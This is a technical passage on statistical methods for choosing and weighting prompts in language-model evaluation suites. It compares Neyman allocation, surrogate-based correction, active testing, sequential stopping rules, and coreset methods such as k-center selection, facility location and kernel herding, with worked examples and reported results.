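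If the noise differs between strata, a weighted analysis divides each entry of the matrix by σₕ². c-optimality then gives the Neyman suite of 276 and 124 prompts, and G-optimality gives the suite with equal errors, 23 and 377. *When and How to Pilot* (Yamin, 2026) describes the c-optimal rule for experiments with a treatment and a control group, where each cell gets observations in proportion to its importance for the target multiplied by the noise in its mean. D-optimality still gives 200 and 200, because the unequal σₕ only multiply the determinant by a constant. The equivalence of D- and G-optimality in the form Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved therefore needs equal noise.

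The allocation formulas agree, but stratified sampling adds random selection within each stratum. The linear model treats all unusual requests as interchangeable, so under it, running one unusual request 124 times is as good as running 124 different ones. If that one request always fails, the estimated failure rate for unusual requests is 100%. A random sample from the stratum gives an estimate of its mean failure rate that is correct on average, however much the requests differ, but it doesn't estimate the failure rate of any one request.

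### Finding out where scores vary

Neyman allocation requires each stratum's standard deviation, σₕ, before the evaluator has any scores. The evaluator can estimate σₕ from a small pilot and use the estimates to allocate the rest of the budget, but this works badly when failures are rare. A pilot of 20 ordinary requests has an 82% chance of containing no failures, which makes the estimated standard deviation zero. The formula then assigns no more prompts to ordinary requests, which make up 90% of traffic, and the overall standard error is 2.0 points, compared with 0.84 for simple random sampling.

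Morikawa and colleagues avoid this by treating each standard deviation as uncertain. At every step, their method draws a plausible variance for each stratum, given the scores so far, and adds a prompt to the stratum where that variance implies the largest gain. A stratum with few scores has a wide range of plausible variances, so it keeps getting prompts until its variance is better known. When they replayed the method on CivilComments, with strata based on a classifier's confidence, its mean squared error stayed within about 8% of the error from allocating with the true standard deviations and was 7% to 14% lower than with equal allocation. After small pilots, simpler methods that treated the estimated variances as exact could have errors more than ten times as large.

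The alternative is a surrogate, a cheap predictor of the scores such as a smaller model or a language-model judge. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, have a smaller model answer every question in the pool ten times. They then proceed as follows:

1. Group the ten answers by meaning and compute their semantic entropy, which is zero if all the answers agree and grows as they spread over more meanings.
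2. Put the questions with zero entropy in one stratum and divide the rest into four strata by entropy.
3. Let p be the average share of the most common answer in a stratum. Allocate questions in proportion to the stratum's size times √(p(1 − p)) + 0.75.
4. Draw questions at random within each stratum, grade the larger model's answers and weight the strata by their share of the pool.

The estimate is provably unbiased for any strata and any allocation with at least one question in each stratum, even if the smaller model does not resemble the larger one. The table compares several ways to divide the budget over the same strata on MMLU-Redux, a set of 3,000 academic questions. It gives the mean squared error of each as a percentage of that of simple random sampling, averaged over budgets of 50 to 800 questions.

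| Allocation | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Proportional to size | 91.4% |
| Equal | 90.9% |
| Proportional to the square root of size | 86.3% |
| Approximate Neyman | 83.7% |
| Neyman with true standard deviations | 82.8% |

The largest reduction these strata allow is only 17%, and approximate Neyman allocation comes close to it. The square-root rule achieves much of the same gain over proportional allocation without estimating the variation. The constant 0.75 in approximate Neyman allocation limits how much sampling rates can differ between strata. Since √(p(1 − p)) is at most 0.5, the method never samples one stratum at more than 1.67 times the rate of another, whereas exact Neyman allocation in the running example uses a ratio of four. A larger constant moves the suite closer to proportional allocation, while a smaller one makes it more sensitive to errors in the surrogate.

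Liu, Liu and colleagues report that the method reduced mean squared error by up to 28% at 70 questions on four benchmarks, including one with 198 questions and one with images. It needed 15% to 28% fewer graded answers than simple random sampling to reach the same precision, with an average saving of 22.9%. The smaller model has to answer the whole pool ten times, so the method is worthwhile when grading, or running the larger model, is much more expensive than running the smaller one.

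### Weighting individual prompts

An evaluator can also give each prompt its own probability of selection. If πᵢ is the probability that prompt i enters the suite and yᵢ is its score, the inverse-probability-weighted estimate is

(1/N) Σ yᵢ/πᵢ,

where the sum runs over the prompts in the suite. Prompt i contributes yᵢ/(Nπᵢ) with probability πᵢ and nothing otherwise, so its expected contribution is yᵢ/N. Adding these up gives the pool's mean score. The argument requires that every πᵢ is known and greater than zero, and it makes no assumption about the scores. Stratified sampling is the special case in which πᵢ is nₕ divided by the number of pool prompts in stratum h.

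If the evaluator draws prompts one at a time with replacement, the variance is smallest when the chance of selection is proportional to the square root of the expected squared score. For yes-or-no scores, this square root is √f(x). In the running example, these probabilities give a standard error of 0.66 points, almost the same as Neyman allocation's 0.65. They differ because the number of unusual requests in the suite is again random.

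The evaluator does not know f(x), so the probabilities must come from a surrogate. If the surrogate is wrong, the estimate is still unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average over many suites. But an evaluator draws only one suite, and the estimate from that suite can be far off. Suppose the surrogate rates a tenth of the pool as safe, and the evaluator samples those prompts at a hundredth of the usual rate. Suppose also that the model fails on all of them, which adds 10 points to the true failure rate. A suite of 400 contains 0.4 of these prompts on average. About two suites in three contain none, so their estimates leave out the 10 points. In the other suites, each such prompt adds 25 points to the estimate.

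Mixing in some uniform sampling limits how much a wrong surrogate can distort the estimate. If half of the selection probability is uniform, no prompt has more than twice the weight it would have under uniform sampling, and a single failure can add at most half a point to the estimate. The suite also contains at least 20 of the supposedly safe prompts on average, enough to show that the surrogate is wrong.

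### Correcting the average with a surrogate

A surrogate that predicts every score in the pool can also help after the evaluator has collected the grades. Let g(x) be the surrogate's prediction. The prediction-powered estimate is

average of g over the pool + average of (score − g) over the suite.

The first term uses the whole pool, and the second corrects the surrogate's errors. With a simple random sample, the expected value of the second term is the surrogate's average error, so the estimate is unbiased however poor the predictions are. The variance of the estimate is the variance of score − g, divided by n. A bad surrogate can increase this variance because subtracting unrelated predictions adds noise.

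To guard against this, the evaluator can multiply g by a factor λ in both terms. The best λ reduces the estimate's variance to 1 − ρ² times its original value, where ρ is the correlation between scores and predictions. The evaluator then needs 25% fewer prompts for the same precision if ρ is 0.5, and 81% fewer if ρ is 0.9. If predictions and scores have equal variance, λ = 1 reduces the estimate's variance whenever ρ is above 0.5, and λ = 0.5 does so whenever ρ is above 0.25. Choosing λ from the same scores used in the estimate introduces a bias that disappears as the suite grows.

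If the surrogate predicts the stratum mean for each prompt, score − g contains only within-stratum variation, and the correction removes the same 12% of the variance as proportional allocation. Correction and stratification thus use the same information, so an evaluator who has already used it in sampling gains less from using it again in the estimate.

The correction can also change which prompts are worth grading, because the choice now depends on where the surrogate's errors vary. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix, 2026) derives Neyman allocation for this case, using the standard deviation of the errors instead of the scores. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) does the same for individual selection probabilities. Its method outperformed earlier ones on tables of numerical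 data and on image classification, but the paper does not test it on language models.

### Active testing of language models

Active testing uses a surrogate model to choose which inputs to grade, usually one at a time. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) reduced the computation enough to make this practical for large models. In earlier versions, the evaluator retrained the surrogate after every new label. Berrada and colleagues instead put a few labelled examples in the surrogate's prompt and never update it. An input's chance of selection depends on how much the surrogate and the model under test disagree.

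They estimate the average loss with LURE, the levelled unbiased risk estimator. The m-th of M inputs gets the weight

1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × ( 1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1 ),

where q was its probability of selection among the inputs that remained. Under uniform selection q is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. The weights also become 1 if the evaluator tests the whole pool, since the result is then exact.

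Active testing was compared with random selection on four text-classification tasks, using Llama 2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters. With budgets of up to 400 labels, it typically reduced estimation error by 25% to 50%, with a median of 32%. The 7-billion-parameter surrogate also worked for the 70-billion-parameter model. In one test, selecting by the surrogate's own uncertainty also worked well, which matters to an evaluator who pays for every run.

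These gains are for the logarithmic loss, which becomes very large when a model gives the correct answer a low probability. A few inputs can therefore dominate the average, and finding them helps a great deal. Yes-or-no grades have no such extremes, so the gains may not carry over.

The method failed in one setting, where the 70-billion-parameter model served as both surrogate and target on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences. Berrada and colleagues traced the failure to mislabeled examples, which made up 75% of the 45 examples with the highest losses. Removing the high-loss examples solved the problem. Both versions of the model gave the wrong labels a low probability, so the surrogate did not predict the high loss on these examples. They rarely entered the sample, but each one that did had a large weight.

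Berrada and colleagues also tried averaging the surrogate's predicted losses over the pool without a weighted correction. This did well in one case on a hate-speech dataset but was otherwise much worse than LURE. A crude surrogate can be too inaccurate to replace the grades but still good enough to choose inputs, because the weights correct for its mistakes.

LURE has worked less well on written answers than on classification. Liu, Liu and colleagues adapted it to four written-answer benchmarks, using two measures of the surrogate's uncertainty, and neither version beat simple random sampling on any benchmark. They attribute this to the individual weights, which become very large when the surrogate is certain about a question that is hard for the larger model. Stratified sampling averages out such mistakes because all questions in a stratum share one weight.

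### Separating the gains

Studies often compare a simple random sample with a complete procedure that has its own strata, selection rule and correction. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, instead changed one part of the procedure at a time. They used three datasets in which people had compared pairs of answers, and a fourth, AttributedQA, in which people had judged whether the evidence cited by 19 systems supported the systems' answers. An automatic judge had scored every answer. The evaluator could obtain human labels for a quarter of each pool.

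Their reference procedure divides the answers into ten strata by the judge's score, allocates labels proportionally and takes the weighted average of the human labels. The table shows how the mean squared error changed when they altered one part of the procedure.

| Change to the reference procedure | Three preference datasets | AttributedQA |
|---|---|---|
| No strata by score | 7% to 62% higher | more than doubled for over half of the systems |
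| Best possible linear correction added | 1.0% to 3.5% lower | 1.5% to 5.3% lower |
| Neyman allocation from the judge's probabilities | 7% lower to 4% higher | 49.5% lower to 71.7% higher |

The correction added little when the strata were already based on the judge's scores, even with the best coefficients, which Liu, Zou and colleagues computed from the complete human labels. Without such strata, a fitted correction lowered the error by 5% to 38% on the preference datasets. With ten strata, fitting a separate coefficient in each made the estimate 3% to 9% worse, because each stratum had too few labels to fit one well.

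Unequal allocation had a larger effect, which could reduce or increase the error. For one AttributedQA system, people had given the same label to every answer in the five strata with the lowest scores, so moving labels from these strata to others lost no precision and halved the error. For another, the judge gave scores close to 1 to the answers in the top stratum, but people accepted only 77% of them. The high scores led to a low variance estimate, so the allocation formula cut that stratum from 25 labels to five, and the error rose by 71.7%. Making the judge's probabilities more extreme increased the error in 26 of 27 configurations, while making them more moderate reduced it in 20.

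These results also make active testing seem less effective. One published method beat random selection within its own procedure for 18 of the 19 systems, but it beat the simple reference for only four. Proportional allocation across ten strata provided most of the method's advantage over a random sample.

An allocation can estimate systems' means more precisely and still be worse at identifying the best system. With 250 labels per system, the judge-based Neyman allocation gave more accurate means than proportional allocation for 13 of the 19 systems, but it identified the best system less often (97.2% of simulations versus 99.1%). A ranking depends on differences between estimates, and part of the error in those differences cancels when all systems are sampled on the same questions. Less of it cancels when each system has its own unequal allocation.

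Confidence intervals also need a separate check. When Liu, Zou and colleagues used a pilot to set the allocation and then averaged all the labels together, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true mean only 75% to 91% of the time. One cause is bias, because the pilot's results affect how many more labels a stratum gets and therefore how much weight the pilot labels have. The other is that the usual variance estimate is often far too small. An alternative estimator with no bias in its mean or variance still covered the true value only 85% to 93% of the time, because its variance estimates were often too small and occasionally very large, even though they were correct on average. Known selection probabilities make the estimate of the mean correct on average, but they don't ensure that a small suite gives a reliable estimate of its error.

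Liu, Zou and colleagues recommend the reference procedure for an evaluator who has automatic scores but no earlier human labels, with five to ten strata, or fewer when the budget is small. All their comparisons concern the mean over a fixed pool. An evaluator who needs the mean of a small group still has to sample extra prompts from that group.

### Stopping as soon as the evidence is clear

Neyman allocation minimises the variance for a fixed number of labels. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) studies the case where a developer collects labels one at a time and stops once it is clear whether an update made a model better by more than a tolerance, worse by more than a tolerance, or neither. Its method, SOLD, keeps the probability of a wrong decision below a set level no matter when the developer stops. SOLD uses a judge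 both to choose prompts and to correct the estimate.

The test for whether an update is an improvement works like a series of bets. The developer starts with a notional stake of 1 and, before each label arrives, bets part of it that the new version is better by more than the tolerance. If the new version is not better by that much, the stake is unlikely ever to grow very large, so a large enough stake lets the developer conclude that the update is an improvement. The stake must never become negative, whichever prompt is drawn and whatever its label, so the worst possible label limits the size of every bet.

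Neyman allocation can give a single label a very large weighted error. A prompt's outcome is 1 if only the new version answers correctly, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the judge gives a probability of 0.99 that only the new version is right on one prompt, and probabilities of 0.4 each way on another. The outcomes have standard deviations of 0.16 and 0.89, so Neyman allocation labels the first prompt about a sixth as often as the second. But the first outcome could still be −1, almost 2 below the prediction, and the prompt's low selection probability would give that error a large weight. This possibility limits the size of the bets about eleven times as much as the second prompt does, even though an outcome of −1 on the first prompt has a probability of only 0.005.

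This problem grows as the judge improves, because a better judge is nearly certain about more prompts. In the hardest simulated case, the new version was better by 7 points and the tolerance was 5. Raising the judge's accuracy from 93.3% to 99.9% increased the number of labels Neyman allocation needed from 1,426 to 2,743. SOLD labels every prompt at a rate at least proportional to how far the outcome could fall below the prediction, and it needed 518 labels with the more accurate judge.

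Zhou and colleagues also replayed updates of real models on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge. The average number of labels relative to SOLD was:

| Method | Labels relative to SOLD |
|---|---|
| Uniform selection with the judge's correction | 1.36 |
| Half Neyman, half uniform, with correction | 1.82 |
| Uniform selection without the judge | 5.41 |
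| Neyman allocation with correction | 9.47 |

Here the correction saved far more than the choice of prompts did. Random selection with the correction came within 36% of SOLD, while Neyman allocation did worse than ignoring the judge. This comparison favours correction more than Liu, Zou and colleagues' does, because its uniform methods did not use the judge's scores to form strata.

An evaluator who fixes the budget in advance does not have to keep a stake above zero, so Neyman allocation still gives the smallest variance if the standard deviations are right. But the evaluator also gets few labels from the strata where the judge is nearly certain, and those labels would reveal the judge's mistakes. For the AttributedQA system whose top stratum lost most of its labels, a fixed judge-based allocation of 100 labels gave nominal 95% intervals that contained the true mean 85.5% of the time.

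## How do coreset methods choose prompts?

Coreset methods pick each prompt by its position in feature space so that the suite resembles the pool, whereas stratified sampling picks prompts at random within each stratum. Coreset methods need no earlier scores and no surrogate, only a feature map and a way to measure the distance or similarity between two prompts. But because they don't select prompts at random, the estimated mean isn't guaranteed to be correct on average for every possible f. Their guarantees depend on f varying smoothly with the features.

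A suite can resemble a pool in several ways. Suppose the pool has 100 prompts and the feature map gives each a single number, with 90 prompts at 0, nine at 2 and one at 10. The evaluator can run two of them. The table compares three suites by the largest and average distances from a pool prompt to its nearest selected prompt, and by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how much the suite's distribution differs from the pool's. The MMD here uses the Gaussian kernel with length scale 1.

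| Positions of the two prompts | Largest distance | Mean distance | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 10 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.65 |
| 0 and 2 | 8 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| 0 and 0 | 10 | 0.28 | 0.13 |

Each method's suite is best on a different measure. k-center selection minimises the largest distance from any deployment prompt to its nearest chosen prompt, facility location keeps the typical distance small, and kernel herding chooses prompts to make the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the suite and the deployment distribution small.

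### k-center selection

The largest distance from any pool prompt to its nearest selected prompt is the covering radius r. Finding the suite with the smallest covering radius is NP-hard, so evaluators use a greedy rule called farthest-first traversal:

1. Start with any prompt.
2. For every prompt in the pool, compute the distance to the nearest selected prompt.
3. Add the prompt for which this distance is largest.
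4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the suite has n prompts.

In *Does coverage explain core-set active learning?*, Equilbey (2026) cites a 1985 result by Teofilo Gonzalez that this rule gives a radius at most twice the smallest possible. To see why, let x be the prompt farthest from the finished suite, at distance r. The n selected prompts and x are all at least r apart, because the rule always adds the farthest prompt and the distance to the farthest prompt never increases as the suite grows. For any other suite of n prompts, at least two of these n + 1 prompts must share a nearest prompt in that suite. If both were closer than r/2 to that shared prompt, they would be less than r apart, which is impossible. So every suite of n prompts has a radius of at least r/2.

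The proof needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. One minus the cosine similarity of two embeddings does not, but the Euclidean distance between embeddings scaled to unit length does. Equilbey notes that the greedy rule picks the same prompts with either measure.

k-center selection serves the most demanding target, f(x) at every input. Suppose f changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the evaluator predicts f(x) from the scores of the nearest selected prompt z. Then

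|f(x) − f(z)| ≤ L × distance(x, z) ≤ Lr,

so the error at any pool prompt is at most Lr plus the noise in the scores of z. A single yes-or-no score is too noisy to estimate a probability. With K runs per prompt, the standard error of the estimate of f(z) can be as large as 0.5/√K.

Researchers first used a bound of this kind to choose training data. In *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Sener and Savarese (2017) bounded the gap between a classifier's loss on the whole pool and its loss on the labelled examples it was trained on. Their bound assumes the trained classifier has zero loss on those examples. An evaluator tests a fixed model, so the simpler argument above works without this assumption.

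The bound does need a value for L, and the scores can only show that L is at least a certain size. If one prompt always fails and another at distance Δ never does, L is at least 1/Δ. Suppose every prompt in the pool either always fails or never does, and let Δ be the smallest distance between two prompts with opposite results. Then Lr can be below 1 only if r is below Δ. When r is that small, every prompt in the pool has the same result as its nearest selected prompt, so the bound is informative only when the predictions are already perfect.

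Equilbey measured how many labels this takes on two collections of handwritten digits, where the question is whether nearby images show the same digit. k-center selection required labels for 54% of a pool of 1,297 images before the radius fell below Δ. On a pool of 2,000 images, it required labels for 88% to 93%, depending on which of eight distances it used.

### The price of dimension

In the maximum norm, the distance between two points is their largest difference in any one feature. A prompt then covers a small cube with sides of length 2r. With r = 0.1, each side is 0.2, so covering a unit cube takes five prompts along each dimension:

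- in two dimensions, 5² = 25 prompts;
- in ten dimensions, 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 prompts.

No cleverer arrangement needs fewer, because the small cubes must have at least the volume of the large one.

In two dimensions, a budget of 400 runs allows 16 runs on each of the 25 prompts. If L = 1, so that f can rise from 0 to 1 across the cube, the error is at most 10 percentage points plus noise with a standard error of at most 12.5 points.

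In ten dimensions, 400 prompts cannot achieve a smaller radius than a single prompt in the centre of the cube. The cube has 1,024 corners, each at distance 1 from every other, so a prompt with a radius below 0.5 can cover only one of them. Fewer than 1,024 prompts therefore need a radius of at least 0.5, which is also the radius for the single central prompt. With L = 1, the bound then allows an error of 50 points, which the evaluator could guarantee without running any prompts by predicting 50% everywhere.

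The embeddings of real prompts may lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than the embedding has coordinates, which would make them easier to cover than points that fill a cube. The evaluator can compute r for the pool before running the model. If half of the greedy radius is still too large, no suite of the same size can cover the pool closely enough. The evaluator can also check whether the suite covers a new request by measuring the distance from that request to the nearest selected prompt.

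### Outliers and biased averages

In the example with 100 prompts, k-center selection has to use half its budget on the one prompt at position 10. *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization* (2025) proves that if one point is farther from all the others than any two of the others are from each other, every subset of two or more points with the smallest covering radius includes that point. Leaving it out makes the radius at least its distance to the nearest other point, while including it with any other point gives a smaller radius.

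In a pool of logged requests, such a point could be a corrupted file or a page of repeated characters. Each far-off request takes only one place in the suite, but a large pool may contain hundreds of different ones. Labelling them leaves fewer prompts for the dense parts of the pool. On Equilbey's pool of 2,000 digits, the k-center suites had the smallest radius, as intended, but a larger mean distance than random suites.

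One remedy is to make isolated prompts less likely to be chosen. *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems* (2026) tests a version of farthest-first traversal that also weights each candidate by the density of points around it. This version no longer has the factor-of-two guarantee for the covering radius.

Unusual prompts can help when the aim is to find varied failures. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) uses k-center selection to pick a diverse set from many generated test scenarios. Its weighted version favours scenarios on which language models disagree.

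The average score of such a suite is a poor estimate of the failure rate. Suppose the model fails only on the prompt at position 10. The true failure rate in the pool is 1%, but the suite with prompts at 0 and 10 averages 50%. Running the same two prompts more times would not change this.

Weights can correct part of the bias. The evaluator gives each selected prompt a weight equal to the share of pool prompts that are closest to it. Here the prompt at 0 represents 99 prompts and the one at 10 represents only itself, so the weighted average is 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 1%, which is exact. In general, each pool prompt's f differs from that of its representative by at most L times their distance, so

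error of the weighted mean ≤ L × mean distance,

plus noise. Equilbey proves a similar bound for the loss of a classifier. If the model also fails on all nine prompts at position 2, the true rate is 10% but the weighted average is still 1%. In that case L is 0.5, since f rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 2, and the bound is 0.5 × 0.18 = 9 points, exactly the error. A stratified sample would not have this bias.

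### Facility location

Facility location takes its name from the problem of placing warehouses close to customers. Let w(x, z) ≥ 0 be the similarity of two prompts. The value of a suite S is

F(S) = Σ max w(x, z),

where the sum runs over all prompts x in the pool and the maximum over the prompts z in S. Each pool prompt thus counts only its most similar selected prompt. If the similarity is a constant minus the distance, maximising F is the same as minimising the mean distance, a problem known as k-medoids.

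The greedy algorithm repeatedly adds the prompt that increases F most. Its guarantee relies on diminishing returns, meaning that adding a prompt to a suite never increases F by more than adding it to a smaller suite inside that one. Let F* be the value of the best suite of n prompts. Adding all n of its prompts to the current suite would raise F to at least F*, so by diminishing returns, at least one of them would close at least 1/n of the remaining gap on its own. The greedy choice does at least as well. After n steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/n)ⁿ of its original size, which is less than 1/e. The greedy suite therefore achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of F*.

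The 63% guarantee is weaker than it may sound. If the best suite has an average similarity of 0.9 to the pool, the greedy suite is only guaranteed an average of 0.57. If similarity is one minus distance, the greedy suite's mean distance could be 0.43 instead of 0.1. Adding the same constant to every similarity doesn't change which suite is best, but it changes how far below the best suite the greedy suite can fall.

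Facility location most directly controls how well the nearest selected prompt predicts a typical prompt, so it does not exactly serve any of the three targets. It gives no useful bound on f(x) at every input, because one prompt can be far from the suite without affecting the average much. In the example, it leaves the prompt at position 10 at a distance of 8. A small mean distance bounds the error in the overall mean if the evaluator weights the scores, but this bound assumes that all the errors point in the same direction. On both of Equilbey's digit collections, greedy k-medoids selection led to more accurate classifiers than k-center selection when the features were pixels.

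An evaluator can also build other priorities into the objective. *Submodular Evaluation Subset Selection in Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2026) uses facility location to choose examples for comparing different wordings of an instruction. One version gives more weight to covering examples that are hard for the model.

### Coresets Before Score Sets

The largest test of facility location for choosing prompts is by Yao and colleagues, whose determinant-based methods came up in the discussion of D-optimality. Their main proposal is a facility location method that selects prompts without using any model's scores in the objective. It works as follows:

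1. Join each prompt to its reference answer, or to other grading material such as test code, and compute an embedding of the combined text.
2. Set the similarity of two prompts to the cosine of their embeddings, or to zero if the cosine is negative or the prompts come from different benchmarks.
3. For each prompt, keep only the largest similarities and set the others to zero.
4. Run the greedy algorithm.

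The third step is necessary because most prompts in a benchmark are somewhat similar. Without it, a single prompt could count as similar to most of the others, and after a few choices every remaining candidate would add almost nothing. The number of similarities to keep depends on a parameter that Yao and colleagues tuned on the scores of 12 models before testing on the other six. They did this three times with different groups of models. The procedure therefore uses some scores, even though the similarities are determined by the prompts' text.

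The table gives average relative errors in the test models' scores. The error by area is the average across five areas, such as coding and mathematics.

| Selection | Overall, 80 prompts | Overall, 200 prompts | By area, 80 prompts | By area, 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility location | 5.0% | 5.3% | 14.1% | 11.3% |
| Prompts nearest to k-means cluster centres | 8.0% | 6.1% | 25.4% | 14.1% |
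| Random | 8.4% | 7.9% | 21.3% | 17.4% |
| k-center | 13.9% | 10.6% | 29.0% | 15.0% |
| Hardest prompts | 69.3% | 67.8% | 69.2% | 68.4% |

Facility location had the lowest error in almost every comparison. The exception at these sizes was a determinant-based method, which had an overall error of 4.8% at 200 prompts. Its error by area was 20.2%, so its overall error was low only because errors in different areas cancelled out. Choosing the hardest prompts was by far the worst strategy, because a model's average on hard prompts is a poor estimate of its average on all prompts.

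Features from the text also worked better than features from earlier scores. When Yao and colleagues learned each prompt's features from the models' answers, facility location's overall error at 80 prompts rose from 5.0% to 14.1%. With only 18 models, the learned features were unstable. For one benchmark, the similarities learned from different groups of models had a correlation of 0.30.

As the suite grew from 80 to 200 prompts, facility location's per-area error fell by about a fifth, but its overall error did not. If noise from a small sample were the main cause, both errors would have fallen by more than a third. Part of the error is probably bias, because the estimate averages the selected prompts within each benchmark without weighting them by how many others they represent.

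The target in this experiment also differs from a deployment mean. Yao and colleagues weight each benchmark equally, although one of them, MMLU-Pro, supplies 12,032 of the 61,498 prompts. This target favors rules that spread prompts across benchmarks. Their main comparison doesn't include a random sample stratified by benchmark, which would show how much of the gain comes from this spread. When they let prompts from different benchmarks count as similar, facility location still had a clearly lower error than random selection. Logged requests usually have no reference answers to include in the embedding, so the result may not fully apply to them.

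Facility location also works for choosing whole benchmarks when many scores are available. Yao and colleagues used it to choose among the 57 subjects of MMLU, using scores from 5,451 models. Four subjects explained about 92% of the variation in held-out models' scores on the other 53. Smola found on eleven sets of benchmark results that facility location predicted missing scores practically as well as a criterion that directly rewards accurate prediction.

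### Maximum mean discrepancy

For an evaluator who wants only the overall mean, the suite does not have to be close to every prompt. It has to give the same average as the pool. A kernel k(x, x′), such as the Gaussian one, defines a set of functions built from weighted sums of its bumps, and each function has a norm that grows as it becomes larger or rougher. The MMD is the largest difference between the suite's average and the pool's average over all functions with norm 1. Pronzato (2021), in *Performance analysis of greedy algorithms for minimising a Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, gives the bound that follows for any f in the set:

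|mean of f over the suite − mean of f over the pool| ≤ norm of f × MMD.

The evaluator can compute the MMD without knowing f:

MMD² = average k within the pool − 2 × average k between suite and pool + average k within the suite.

If k is the product φ(x)·φ(x′), the MMD is the distance between the average feature vectors of the suite and the pool. If the features label requests as ordinary or unusual, the MMD is zero when the suite has the same proportions as the pool, such as 360 ordinary and 40 unusual prompts, so minimising it gives proportional allocation. A Gaussian kernel compares the shapes of the two distributions as well as their averages.

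Kernel herding builds a suite one prompt at a time:

1. For every prompt x, compute p(x), its average similarity k(x, x′) to the pool.
2. Pick the prompt with the largest p(x).
3. For every prompt, subtract its average similarity to the selected prompts from p(x), and pick the prompt with the largest difference.
4. Repeat step 3 until the suite has n prompts.

The rule favours prompts that are typical of the pool but unlike those already in the suite. *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016) describes this as a tendency to pick from dense regions that the suite does not yet cover. The first step is the slowest, because computing p(x) exactly for a million prompts takes about a trillion comparisons if the evaluator does not use symmetry. Each later choice needs only one new comparison per prompt.

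A greedy rule can miss the best suite. In the example with 100 prompts, herding picks a prompt at 0 and then one at 2, which gives an MMD of 0.53. A variant called greedy MMD minimisation computes the MMD that would result from adding each candidate, and it finds the best pair, which has both prompts at 0. Another approach improves a complete suite by swapping prompts, as Fedorov's exchange algorithm does for D-optimality. Chen, Clément and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Kernel Discrepancies via Subset Selection*, repeatedly make the swap that lowers the discrepancy most. When no swap helps, they change a few points at random and continue, because the suite may be only locally best.

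For any suite, including one from k-center selection, the weights that minimise the MMD solve a system of linear equations and are the same as those of noiseless Bayesian quadrature. Some weights can be negative unless the evaluator rules that out, and a failure on a prompt with a negative weight would lower the estimated failure rate.

### How fast the discrepancy can fall

The MMD of a simple random suite of n prompts falls in proportion to 1/√n. *Low-Rank Thinning* (Carrell, Gong and colleagues, 2025) derives the exact mean of the squared MMD. For a Gaussian kernel with k(x, x) = 1, this mean is at most 1/n, so the MMD of 400 random prompts is typically 0.05 or less.

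*Super-Samples from Kernel Herding* (2012) argues that herding reduces the error like 1/n, so halving the error takes twice as many prompts, rather than the four times as many needed with random selection. But *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* notes that this rate is not certain for kernels that correspond to infinitely many features, such as the Gaussian kernel. Pronzato proves that with such a kernel, the squared MMD of a herded suite is at most 2(2 + ln n)/(n + 1) above the smallest value that any weighting of the pool can reach. For 400 prompts from a pool that is itself the target, this gives an MMD of at most 0.20, four times the figure for a random suite. In Pronzato's numerical examples, the methods did better than their bounds. *Thinned Mean Field Langevin Dynamics* (2026) likewise says that herding and greedy methods perform well in practice but are not guaranteed to beat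 random selection.

Kernel thinning does have such a guarantee. Its basic step, kernel halving, goes through the pool two prompts at a time and keeps one of each pair. The choice is partly random but favors the prompt that keeps the selected half closer to the pool. Ten halvings reduce 409,600 prompts to 400.

The gain from thinning depends on how many independent ways the prompts differ. Carrell and colleagues show that if m directions in the kernel's feature space account for almost all the similarities between prompts, the squared MMD is at most a constant times about 7.4m ln(n)/n², plus a small remainder. For a fixed m, the MMD therefore falls almost as fast as 1/n. But if the constant is 1, this bound on the squared MMD is below 1/n at 400 prompts only when m is at most nine. Requests to a general assistant probably differ in more ways than that, so the guarantee is of little use for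 a suite of a few hundred prompts, even if thinning helps in practice.

The error for a particular f can be much smaller than the bound given by the MMD, which is calculated for the worst function for the suite in question. Chen, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Stationary MMD Points*, prove that the error for a fixed smooth function shrinks faster than the MMD when the points are placed so that no small movement changes the MMD to first order. This helps explain why such methods do well in experiments. However, their algorithm can place points anywhere in the space, while an evaluator has to choose from existing prompts.

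The norm of f is as hard to know as L. For a Gaussian kernel with k(x, x) = 1, a failure probability that ranges from 0 to 1 has a norm of at least 0.5. This holds even after subtracting a constant from f, which does not affect the error. An MMD of 0.05 therefore gives an error bound of 2.5 percentage points at best. The norm is far larger if the model always fails on one prompt and never fails on another with almost the same embedding. The bound may then be too loose to be useful, even though the suite matches the pool closely.

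These bounds also leave out the randomness in the model's answers, which no choice of prompts can remove. For the assistant with the same 20% risk of failure on every unusual request, the plain average over 400 prompts that matched the pool perfectly would be no more precise than proportional allocation, which has a standard error of 0.79 points.

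## How does the choice of features change a coverage claim?

Suppose a pool contains 800 requests about cooking, health, law and programming, half in English and half in Spanish, with 100 for each combination of topic and language. An evaluator who labels prompts only by topic picks one prompt per topic, and all four happen to be in English, so the suite misses the Spanish half of the pool. Coverage measures based only on topic don't show this gap. Every request has the same topic label as a selected prompt, so the covering radius is zero. The suite's topic shares match the pool's, so the MMD is also zero. With one feature per topic, the largest v(x) is 4, which equals the number of features, so the design is D- and G-optimal.

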